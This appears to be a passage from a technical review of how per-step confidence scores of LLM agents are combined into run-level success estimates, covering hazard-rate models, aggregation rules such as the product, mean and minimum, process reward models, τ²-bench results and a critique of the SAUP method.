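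An agent with a constant hazard has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The product rule gives the same decline for independent, equally reliable steps. Ord therefore took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks in a row, failing any one of which can ruin the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

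A constant hazard fits the data only approximately. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, METR found that the 80% length was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length. The success rate therefore drops sooner than a constant hazard predicts and then declines more slowly, as it would if the hazard fell during a task.

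People's success rates fit a constant hazard even less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their hazard were constant, they would complete only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed 20% or more. Ord gives the predicted figure as 6.25%, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but that is also far below the observed rate.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data persuaded him. The analysis used a Weibull curve, in which the hazard falls during the task if the shape parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, with agents at about 0.6 and people at about 0.37.

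If the hazard does fall within a task, a clean prefix makes the next step safer, which is positive prefix coupling. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if each task's hazard is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that unless METR's curve is unusually steep, it could equally come from tasks with constant hazards or tasks with rising ones.

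Zhao's solution is to use repeated attempts at the same task. If every task has its own constant hazard, the chance that two attempts at a 30-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at an equally difficult 60-minute task succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, both short attempts go through the risky opening, so their joint chance of success matches that of one attempt at a task more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, the matching task is less than twice as long.

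For the typical frontier model in METR's newer data, the matching length was about 1.4 times the original, so two successes on a 30-minute task were about as likely as one on a 43-minute task, which points to a rising hazard. No model's interval lay entirely on the falling side. Zhao also compared attempts launched at different times, which avoids errors caused by conditions that a batch of runs shares. In this comparison, the intervals lay entirely on the rising side for all five frontier models in METR's older data and for three of the five models that allowed it in the newer data. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, rather than those with estimated times, none of the ten frontier models had an interval entirely on the rising side.

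These results depend on several assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. One is that attempts are independent once the task is fixed. If attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together for other reasons, the hazard will seem to rise even when it doesn't. Another is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as difficult, the estimated hazard will also rise, even if the agent makes errors no more often late in a run than early.

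Under both explanations, multiplying step confidences based on success rates from short tasks would give too high a result on long ones. The correction would be to lower confidence at late steps if the hazard rises within a run, but from the start if long tasks are harder. Zhao proposes telling the two explanations apart by running agents repeatedly on nested parts of the same task, such as the first half and then the whole, and by injecting errors into some runs to see how often later steps fail as a result.

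## Do the average, the worst step or the last step work better?

Multiplying step confidences requires accurate probabilities and some knowledge of how errors are linked. People who run agents rarely have either, so many researchers use simpler rules instead. The table applies six of these rules to the flight change, whose step confidences were 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.95.

| Rule | Calculation | Flight change |
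|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the confidences and divide by T | 0.87 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply them and take the T-th root | 0.86 |
| Root mean square of the doubts | Square each doubt (1 − c_t), average, take the root, subtract from 1 | 0.81 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest | 0.60 |
| First step | Take c₁ | 0.95 |
| Last step | Take c_T | 0.95 |

Three of the usual rules differ only in how they combine the negative logarithms of the step confidences. For the five steps, these are 0.05, 0.11, 0.51, 0.05 and 0.05. Their sum is 0.77, their maximum is 0.51 and their average is 0.15. Converting the three results back to confidences gives the product (0.46), the minimum (0.60) and the geometric mean (0.86). Oh and colleagues point out that the sum of step uncertainties is always at least the maximum, which is always at least any weighted average. The product is therefore never above the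 minimum, which is never above the geometric mean.

### What each rule assumes

If the confidences are calibrated, their arithmetic mean is the expected share of correct steps, whether or not the errors are independent. With a mean of 0.87 over five steps, 4.35 steps are right on average. But the traveller needs all five to be right, and the chance of that cannot exceed the smallest probability for any single step, here 0.60. Both means are therefore too high for a task that fails whenever a step does.

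Averaging also hides a weak step in a long run. If the flight change had 45 more steps at 0.95, the arithmetic mean would rise to 0.94 while the minimum stayed at 0.60. The geometric mean reacts more strongly to low values. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses it for that reason, arguing that one catastrophic failure can invalidate a whole chain of reasoning. This works for short chains, since one step at 0.05 and four at 0.95 give a geometric mean of 0.53, but the effect weakens as the run gets longer. The root mean square of the doubts is a compromise between the mean and the minimum, because squaring gives larger doubts more weight. Squaring the confidences instead would give more weight to the high ones. For the original flight change, the result would be 0.88, which is above the ordinary mean.

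The minimum equals the chance that every step is right only if the steps' errors overlap as much as their probabilities allow. In the flight change, every other error would have to occur in a run where the search was also wrong. The inputs must also be marginal probabilities. If the errors overlapped this way, the conditional probabilities, each given that the earlier steps were right, would be 0.95, 0.947, 0.667, 1 and 1. Their product is 0.60, the true chance that every step is right, but their minimum is 0.667.

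Real steps don't seem to be linked strongly enough for the minimum to be accurate. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, under the lenient label, the true chance of 20 right steps in a row was 0.62, and the product of the step probabilities was 0.49. If all steps were equally reliable, the minimum would have been about 0.96, which is much further from 0.62.

The minimum also depends on the number of steps, though less obviously than the product does. Suppose the true value is 0.80 at every step, and each reported score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected minimum is 0.74 over 5 steps, 0.71 over 20 and 0.67 over 100, so a longer run looks worse only because it has more chances to produce a low score. The expected mean stays at 0.80, and its noise shrinks as the number of steps grows.

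The last-step rule assumes that the final confidence reflects everything that came before, which is reasonable only if the agent was asked about the whole task rather than its last action. The first-step rule assumes that the request largely determines whether the agent will succeed. Its advantage is that it can be used before the agent has done any harm.

### Evidence from mathematical solutions

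Researchers compared these rules on written mathematical solutions before testing them on agents. A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a solution. To test one, researchers usually use *best-of-N* selection: they generate N solutions to a problem, combine each solution's step scores into one number, select the solution with the highest number and check its final answer. This tests only whether a rule ranks attempts at the same problem well, so the combined scores don't have to be probabilities.

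Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a version of GPT-4 on human labels for individual steps. They scored each solution by the product of its step scores, which they interpreted as the probability that every step was correct. They tested this on 500 competition problems with 1,860 solutions each. Choosing the solution with the highest product gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time, and choosing by the lowest step score instead gave 77.6%. When they counted ambiguous steps as wrong instead of right, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The two methods therefore differed by two or three problems out of 500. They kept the product but noted that it is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

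Later comparisons also found small differences between most of the rules. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step with the product on eight solutions per problem. The last step did one percentage point better on solutions written by Llama-3.2-1B, and the two rules were within 0.1 points of each other for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the maximum worked poorly, as one would expect, since one excellent step cannot make up for an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopted the minimum because one error invalidates a proof.

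Larger differences appear when the step scores mean different things. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last-step rule did poorly for reward models trained on human step labels, but much better for those trained on final outcomes or automatically generated labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern and explained it. Automatic labeling restarts the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. A model trained on such labels estimates the chance of eventual success, so its last score already reflects the earlier steps. Human labels mark whether each step is correct, so the scores of a model trained on them have to be combined, and the product and the minimum worked better than the last score alone.

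Agents' confidences differ in the same way. A forecast for the whole task behaves like the automatic labels, so its latest value is the natural one to use. Confidences in single actions behave like the human labels. But the two kinds of score can be hard to tell apart in practice. Zhang and colleagues also found that in existing reward models, a large share of the lowest scores were for the final-answer step. In those cases the minimum and the last step's score are the same number, so comparing the two rules does little to show which works better.

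The accuracy of the step scores matters too. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scored steps for validity and for redundancy. The minimum beat both means by a large margin for validity, but the means did slightly better for redundancy. The paper suggests that its redundancy scores were less accurate and that averaging reduced the noise. Taking the minimum works well when a low score reliably marks an error, but it can also pick out a sound step whose score is low only because of noise.

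Averaging can understate differences between models when the step scores are good. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a reward model that averaged its step scores rated the lowest-ranked language model about 23% below the top one. Under a stricter measure that penalises structural errors, the gap was about 52%. The paper attributes the smaller gap under averaging to partial credit, since a flawed solution can still contain many valid steps.

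### What happens when a step is missing?

Multiplying step scores favors solutions that leave steps out. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, while nine have a product of 0.63. The geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how often leaving out a step changes which solution a rule selects. The test used pools of 32 solutions per problem, seven step-scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems. Zheng deleted one reasoning step from a copy of a solution, scored the copy again and put it in the pool in place of another candidate.

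The selection changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model and problem set, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Eleven of these differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. The result also held when Zheng excluded cases where the replaced candidate had been either rule's original choice. For a recent scoring model from the Qwen team, however, the differences in the remaining cases were only 1.3 and 2.0 points, and both narrowly missed significance in an exact test.

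The choice of rule barely affected accuracy. On the unedited pools, with the Qwen model scoring the steps, the product and the geometric mean each selected a correct answer to 447 of 500 school problems. On 500 competition problems, the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. The two rules selected different solutions for 121 of the school problems and 216 of the competition problems, but usually both solutions had the right answer. Zheng does not claim that these disagreements show worse reasoning.

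A skipped step can matter more for an agent than for a mathematical solution whose answer is right anyway. If the airline agent didn't check the fare rules, the product for the flight change would rise from 0.46 to 0.51, the geometric mean would fall from 0.86 to 0.85, and the minimum would stay at 0.60. None of these scores would show that the agent never checked whether the ticket could be changed.

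### Calibration under three rules

For agents, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the last, mean and minimum rules on ALFWorld and WebShop, using the confidence that the agent stated at each step. These are the calibration errors for a plain ReAct agent:

| Task | Last step | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
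| WebShop | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |

The minimum had the lowest error on both ALFWorld and WebShop, but all three rules were badly calibrated. The minimum probably did slightly better because the agent was overconfident, so any rule that gives lower values would be closer to the truth. If so, its advantage is not evidence that errors at different steps are strongly linked. Keeping the agent's earlier confidences and its reasons for them in the context helped far more than the choice of rule, and reduced the error under the minimum rule to 0.104 on ALFWorld and 0.138 on WebShop.

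### Token probabilities in 20 settings

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) is the broadest comparison on agents. It tested five models (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on four sets of tasks that require several turns of tool use. These were 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and the 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once, choosing the most probable token at each step, and the benchmark graded the run as a success or a failure. The agents wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, which made the token probabilities available for every model. The scores used only the tokens of the action, not the reasoning before it.

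In their main comparison, Bouchard and Chauhan scored each turn in three ways: the probability of the action's text, its length-normalised version, and a confidence based on token entropy. They then combined each score over the run by taking the first turn, the mean, the minimum or the last turn. Testing these 12 combinations on 20 pairs of model and task set gave 240 results.

Of these 240 AUROC values, 91 were below 0.5, meaning that failed runs tended to get higher confidence scores than successful ones. About half would fall below 0.5 if the scores carried no information, so that count alone isn't alarming. But 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, where chance alone would produce about six. Fifteen of the 21 were on telecom and five on airline. Six is only a rough benchmark because many of the values come from the same runs, but some of the reversals are probably real.

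The choice of rule could matter more than the choice of score. A larger set of results adds two weighted averages, one in which the weights fall from T to 1 over the run and one in which they rise from 1 to T. These are AUROC values for two of the models:

| Rule | Qwen3.5-9B, telecom, text probability | Qwen3.5-9B, telecom, length-normalised | gpt-4o-mini, retail, length-normalised | gpt-4o-mini, telecom, length-normalised |
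|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Early turns weighted more | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Late turns weighted more | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Last turn | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

In the first column, changing the rule from the mean to the first turn lowers the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.228 on the same runs and token probabilities.

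On the airline tasks, the mean did badly for every model. With length-normalised probabilities, its AUROC was 0.41 for gpt-4o-mini, 0.52 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.34 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.25 for MiniMax-M3. Oh and colleagues used the same kind of average in their pilot on retail and telecom tasks, where the results were weak but mostly above chance. Results were better on BFCL, where the mean or minimum of the entropy-based score reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models.

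No rule worked across the customer-service tasks. Over the 15 pairs of model and task set in τ²-bench, the best single combination was the last turn's text probability, with an average AUROC of 0.53. Choosing the best combination for each pair after seeing the outcomes raised the average only to 0.62. Controls modelled on SAUP's weighting scored below 0.53. Asking the model to assess its finished run or comparing several runs was usually more informative.

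Bouchard and Chauhan also scored each run by its number of turns, treating shorter runs as safer. This score did better than any of the rules above, with an average AUROC of 0.66 over the same 15 pairs. The final turn count is a fair baseline because most of the scores it is compared with also need the finished run, and it uses no token probabilities.

The figures for individual pairs are imprecise. The median 95% interval is ±0.10 for pairs with at least 20 runs of the rarer outcome (success or failure) and ±0.17 for the eight pairs with fewer, such as Qwen2.5-7B on airline, which succeeded on only 10 of 50 tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore advise against treating small differences between rules as established. Errors by the simulated customer may have caused some failures, and grades on another 40 retail tasks depended partly on another language model's judgment. Grading errors limit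 how well any score can appear to perform.

Each model's AUROC here compares runs on different tasks, whereas best-of-N selection compares attempts at the same problem. A rule can therefore do well in mathematics and fail on τ²-bench, where a run's length and the kinds of step it contains depend partly on the task.

### Why does a rule reverse between domains?

The minimum falls as a run gets longer, as in the example with noisy scores, so a low minimum predicts failure when failed runs are longer and success when successful runs are longer. The gpt-4o-mini results fit this explanation. On retail, successful runs averaged 11.1 turns and failed runs 15.7, and the minimum had an AUROC of 0.72. On telecom, successful runs were longer, at 16.1 turns against 14.1, and the AUROC was 0.24. Setting aside the telecom runs with the lowest minimum would leave a lower success rate than setting runs aside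 at random.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-9B's failed telecom runs were much longer than its successful ones, averaging 25.4 turns against 17.2, yet the minimum scored about 0.5. Only 12 of gpt-4o-mini's 114 telecom runs succeeded, so its average of 16.1 is also uncertain.

The mean doesn't automatically fall as a run gets longer, but it does depend on the run's mix of steps. A tool call follows a fixed format, so its tokens may be easier to predict than those of a message to a customer. Suppose the average token probability is 0.98 in tool calls and 0.85 in messages. MiniMax-M3's successful airline runs averaged 11.7 turns, including 4.8 tool calls, and its failed runs averaged 19.2 turns, including 11.7 tool calls. The mean would then be about 0.90 for a successful run and 0.93 for a failed one, so the failed run would look safer even though the agent was no more certain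 of either kind of step.

For all five models, tool calls made up a larger share of turns in failed airline runs than in successful ones. For gpt-4o-mini on retail, where the mean worked fairly well, their share was smaller in failed runs. This pattern is only suggestive, because Bouchard and Chauhan did not test the explanation and Qwen3.5-9B on telecom is an exception. Its failed runs also had a smaller share of tool calls, but the mean of the length-normalised scores was still below chance.

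Message length can also produce a misleading signal. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the mean had an AUROC of 0.73 with text probabilities and 0.34 after length normalisation. Both versions use the same token probabilities, so the difference comes from the number of tokens in each action. The 0.73 may therefore reflect how much the agent wrote more than how confident it was.

A score that consistently ranks tasks in the wrong order is still useful, because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.228 into 0.772. But the direction has to be known in advance, and it can change with the model even on the same tasks. On telecom tasks, the first-turn rule applied to text probabilities had an AUROC of 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B. Finding the direction requires graded runs from the same model and the same kind of task, and choosing a rule from those runs can mislead. The larger set of results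 covers 24 combinations of score and rule for each pair, so with 50 airline tasks, some will probably look good by luck.

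## How does weighting steps by the agent's situation work, and does it help?

The mean, the minimum and the other simple rules use only a step's confidence and, at most, its position in the run. But an agent can be confident at every step while following the wrong trail, as in the example of the garage footage. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) is meant to correct for this by giving more weight to uncertainty at steps where the run seems to have gone off course. Zhao and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version, *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, the next year (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The two versions score steps differently but use the same final formula and report the same results.

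### The score for one step

In the preprint, a step's score is the average log-probability of the tokens in its thought and action, (1/(N + M)) Σ log P(token), where N and M are the numbers of thought and action tokens.

The printed equation mistakenly sets this expression equal to 1/(N + M) times the *product* of the token probabilities, without a logarithm. For ten tokens with probability 0.9 each, the product divided by ten is 0.035, while the sum of the logs divided by ten is −0.105. Zhao and colleagues almost certainly meant the sum of the logs, because it matches the length-normalised score of Malinin and Gales, which they cite.

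The printed equation also has no minus sign, so every score is negative and more uncertain steps get lower scores. This doesn't affect SAUP, because its final formula squares the scores, but an arithmetic mean would rank more uncertain runs as less uncertain.

The published version restores the minus sign and, in a larger change, averages over the thought and the action separately, then adds the two averages. Suppose a thought has 40 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 0.1, and the action has 10 tokens with an average of 0.6. The preprint's score, ignoring its sign, is 0.20, and the published score is 0.70. The second formula seems better suited to agents, since a long, fluent thought no longer outweighs a short tool call in the average. However, both versions report identical results, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

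The published version also describes the score as an entropy, which is an average over everything the model might have written and would normally require several samples. Zhao and colleagues could not access GPT-4o's internals, and for that model they report results for SAUP but not for two entropy baselines. This suggests that in practice they scored only the text the agent wrote.

### Measuring how far a run has strayed

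SAUP estimates the agent's situation from two distances:

- *Inquiry drift*, written D_a, is the distance between the user's question and the whole run so far, including its thoughts, actions and observations.
- *Inference gap*, written D_o, is the distance between a step's action and the observation that came back.

Both come from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Zhao and colleagues used a version trained on SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which cannot be answered from the accompanying passage. The model scores a pair of texts, and the distance is the inverse of that score. "Inverse" could mean 1 divided by the score or 1 minus the score, and the method section does not specify which. For a score of 0.1, the distance would be 10 under the first reading and 0.9 under the second, so the choice strongly affects how much one odd step can count.

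Zhao and colleagues illustrate inquiry drift with the question "Does coffee help with weight loss?" The agent starts with caffeine and metabolism, moves on to whether appetite suppressants work, and then looks up which weight-loss programmes recommend coffee. It concludes that coffee is an effective way to lose weight, which Zhao and colleagues count as wrong. Each step follows easily from the one before, so the token probabilities indicate little uncertainty even though the drift rises from low to high.

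The paper illustrates the inference gap with the question of whether drinking water improves concentration. The agent searches for how large water's effect is compared with other methods and finds a comparison with caffeine. Caffeine works faster, so the agent wrongly concludes that water does nothing.

These distances measure whether texts are related, not whether they are right. In the flight change, a search of the wrong airport returns a list of departures, which is a good match for a flight search and is on the topic of the traveller's request. Both distances would probably be small, so the weight would not reveal the mistake. The distances would probably miss the error in the garage example too, because the agent's searches there were on topic.

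### Turning distances into weights

The simplest version of SAUP uses the sum of the two distances as the step's weight. The main version passes them through a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a process moves between hidden states and that each state tends to produce certain observable values. Here the hidden state is whether the run is on track, moderately off track or far off track, and the observable values are the distances.

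Suppose the earlier steps imply that the run is now on track with probability 0.80, moderately off with probability 0.15 and far off with probability 0.05. The current step produces large distances, which are four times as likely when the run is moderately off as when it is on track, and ten times as likely when it is far off. Multiplying the probabilities by 1, 4 and 10 gives 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Dividing by their total gives updated probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

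If the three states have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the step's average weight rises from 1.25 to 1.84. A second step with equally large distances would raise it to about 2.5, if we ignore any movement between states in the meantime. Several odd observations in a row therefore raise the weight much more than a single one does.

Earlier trouble can also keep the model's weights high after the distances return to normal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent has to find a state senator's birthplace. Its searches fail, so it looks up Barack Obama instead and later answers "Honolulu, Hawaii". Both distances are low at the final step because the agent is only summarizing what it found. The hidden state is still far off track, so the step keeps a high weight, whereas adding the distances would have given it a low one.

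The hidden Markov model has to learn how often runs move between states and which distances each state produces. Zhao and colleagues calculated the distances for a set of training runs and had people label the hidden state at each step. They then fitted the model with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed distances as likely as possible. This algorithm does not need labels, and they do not explain exactly how they used the labels with it. The labels may have supplied starting values or identified what each fitted state represented.

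Other details also matter for reproducing the method. In the text, the model receives the two distances as a pair, but in the printed algorithm it receives their sum. The paper gives no numerical weights for the states. The algorithm runs the model once, after the agent has finished, so later steps can change the weights of earlier ones. A monitor that has to raise an alarm during the run would have only the distances up to that point.

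Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden Markov model with two neural networks, an LSTM and a small Transformer, on one of the three test sets. The hidden Markov model worked well with few training examples. The networks improved with more data, but the Transformer needed an impractical amount.

### How a weight counters dilution

SAUP combines the step scores U_i and weights W_i of a run with N steps by a weighted *root mean square*:

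U_agent = √( (1/N) Σ (W_i U_i)² )

The method multiplies each score by its weight, squares the products, averages the squares, and takes the square root. In practice, Zhao and colleagues include an extra term for numerical stability but do not specify it.

Squaring gives large scores more influence than an ordinary average does, but a single bad step still counts for less as the run gets longer. The table shows runs in which one step scores 1.0 and every other step scores 0.2 with a weight of 1.

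| Steps in the run | Weight on the bad step | Run's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 3 | 0.25 |

A run with no bad step would score 0.20. Without a weight, one bad step clearly raises the score of a 10-step run but raises that of a 40-step run only slightly. Giving the bad step a weight of 3 raises the 40-step run's score to 0.51. Longer runs still dilute the bad step, and at 400 steps the score falls to 0.25. Because the formula squares the weight, a weight of 3 lets a run grow about nine times as long before the bad step's effect fades to the same degree.

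Weights can also raise the score of a run in which no step looks uncertain. If ten steps all score 0.2 and three of them have a weight of 3, the run scores 0.37, the same as the ten-step run with one unweighted score of 1.0. SAUP is meant to raise scores this way in cases like the coffee question. But if the distances for those three steps are wrong, a sound run scores as high as one with a very uncertain step.

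Because SAUP multiplies each step's uncertainty by a weight, the weight adds little when the agent is very confident. Suppose a run is far off track at all ten steps, but the agent's uncertainty score is only 0.02 at each. With a weight of 3 throughout, the run scores 0.06. An on-track run with ordinary scores of 0.2 and a weight of 1 gets 0.20, so the off-track run looks safer. SAUP works best when an agent that has gone off track still shows some uncertainty.

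Although SAUP is named for propagation, its final formula ignores the order of the steps, so shuffling them along with their weights gives the same score. Information passes between steps only through the distances, which cover the run so far, and through the hidden states. UProp tries to separate the uncertainty a step adds from the uncertainty it inherits, but SAUP does not.

### Results on question answering

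Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with ReAct agents built on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. They used three sets of questions:

- HotpotQA, from which they drew 2,000 questions at random. Human evaluators and ChatGPT judged the free-form answers.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering fields such as law and mathematics, with ten questions from each subject.
- StrategyQA, whose 229 true-or-false questions require the agent to work out the intermediate steps itself.

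The agents could search Wikipedia for HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and Google results for MMLU. The baselines were single-answer uncertainty methods, which ignore the earlier steps. The table shows the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Questions and model | Predictive entropy | Likelihood | Normalised entropy | P(True) | Semantic entropy | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.631 | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.702 | 0.771 |
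| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.617 | 0.622 | 0.635 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | – | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.749 | – | 0.778 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 0.531 | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.528 | 0.548 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 70B | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.560 | 0.605 | 0.638 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | – | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.588 | – | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.787 |
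| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.589 | 0.591 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | – | 0.641 | 0.710 | 0.689 | – | 0.809 |

SAUP beat every baseline in all nine settings. Its lead over the best baseline averaged 0.09 but varied widely. It was 0.19 for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, roughly the "up to 20%" improvement reported in the paper's abstract, and 0.006 for GPT-4o on HotpotQA.

### How much do the weights add?

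SAUP differs from the baselines by using every step and weighting the steps. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues also tested unweighted averages of the step scores and three simpler kinds of weight. Position weights give more importance to later steps, distance weights are the sum of the two distances, and hybrid weights combine both. The last column repeats the results for the hidden Markov model.

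| Questions and model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Root mean square | Position | Distance | Hybrid | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.695 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.728 | 0.739 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
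| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 0.621 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.651 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 70B | 0.596 | 0.591 | 0.615 | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.576 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.668 | 0.755 | 0.732 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.809 | 0.756 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.734 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.809 |

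Using every step helps a little. In all nine settings, the unweighted root mean square had a higher AUROC than normalised entropy, the closest single-answer baseline. The average difference was 0.04.

The learned weights added another 0.07 on average, but most of that came from StrategyQA, where the gain over the unweighted version averaged 0.15. On the other two question sets, the gain averaged less than 0.03. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the learned weights did slightly worse than all three unweighted averages, and simply favouring later steps did best.

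Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAUP helps most on StrategyQA because its questions are harder and lead to longer chains of decisions. It may also be because the answers are only "true" or "false", so the probability of the final text carries little information and almost any signal from the earlier steps would improve on it.

The hidden Markov model added very little. On average, its AUROC was 0.01 higher than that of the plain distances, which need no labelled runs, and on StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B it was 0.03 lower. Zhao and colleagues write that the learned version wins by a clear margin, but their figures don't support this. Differences this small could easily be due to chance on a set of 229 questions. If a third of the answers were wrong, an AUROC near 0.78 would have a standard error of about 0.03.

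The comparison also lacks a version that uses the distances alone, without the token probabilities. On StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, the unweighted scores reached 0.584 and the distance-weighted scores reached 0.755. Nearly all of SAUP's performance there may therefore come from the distances, in which case it is weak evidence about how to combine step uncertainties.

### What the score can be used for

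SAUP outputs an uncertainty score with no upper limit or fixed scale, rather than a confidence in the whole trajectory. The experiments report only AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks runs but not how well it is calibrated. Because SAUP averages over steps, it ignores the extra chances to fail in a longer run, as the geometric mean does.

The learned version also needs people to label the state of each step. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the labels are slow and expensive to produce, can be wrong, and may not carry over to very complex situations. They suggest having language models write the labels. The distances typical of an on-track run probably differ between trivia questions and software repair, so a new domain would need its own labelled runs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* adds that SAUP relies on resources such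 as token probabilities and labelled runs, which people using a commercial model through its provider's interface usually lack. The version with plain distances needs no labels but still requires token probabilities.

Another reason for caution is that the test tasks were short question-answering tasks. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues plotted for StrategyQA, the agent took between two and seven steps. It only looked things up, so no step could do irreversible damage, and the question stayed the same throughout. If a traveller changed her request halfway through a conversation, a growing distance from her first message would be a sign that the agent was responding to the change.

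The experiments also have no baseline that uses only the length of the run. Drift could grow just because longer runs contain more text unrelated to the question. If so, SAUP might be partly detecting long runs, which fail more often on HotpotQA. Length alone can predict success very well. *Uncertainty Decomposition* tested GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld with three ways of asking for confidence, and 1 divided by the number of steps predicted success with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, higher than the product of the agent's confidences in all three cases.

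### SAUP-style weights on tool-use tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan built five scores modelled on SAUP and tested them on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. They scored each turn by the average negative log-probability of its action. They measured the distance between texts as the angle between their vectors from a small sentence-embedding model. They combined the turn scores over a run by taking a weighted root mean square, with five kinds of weight. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 pairs of model and task set.

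| Weight on each step | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same for every step | 0.426 |
| Drift plus gap | 0.426 |
| Hidden Markov model with three states | 0.427 |
| Larger towards the end of the run | 0.433 |
| Position times distance | 0.434 |

On average, all five did worse than guessing and worse than the best simple rule, which scored 0.53. The hidden Markov model beat equal weights in only 7 of the 15 pairs. It averaged 0.34 on telecom, 0.39 on airline and 0.55 on retail. On the function-calling tasks of BFCL it averaged 0.59, but the plain mean of the length-normalised probabilities did better, at 0.63.

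Bouchard and Chauhan do not count this as evidence for or against SAUP. The original method is designed for ReAct runs with separate thoughts, actions and observations, but Bouchard and Chauhan's scores cover only the action. They also had no labels for each step's state, so they fitted the hidden Markov model without labels and ordered its three states by average distance.

They also normalised the weights within each run so that its length would not dominate the score, which could matter because SAUP's printed formula has no such step. If a run is far off track throughout, all its weights are equally high, and normalising makes it look the same as a run that stayed on track. Their scores could therefore reflect only differences between steps of the same run.

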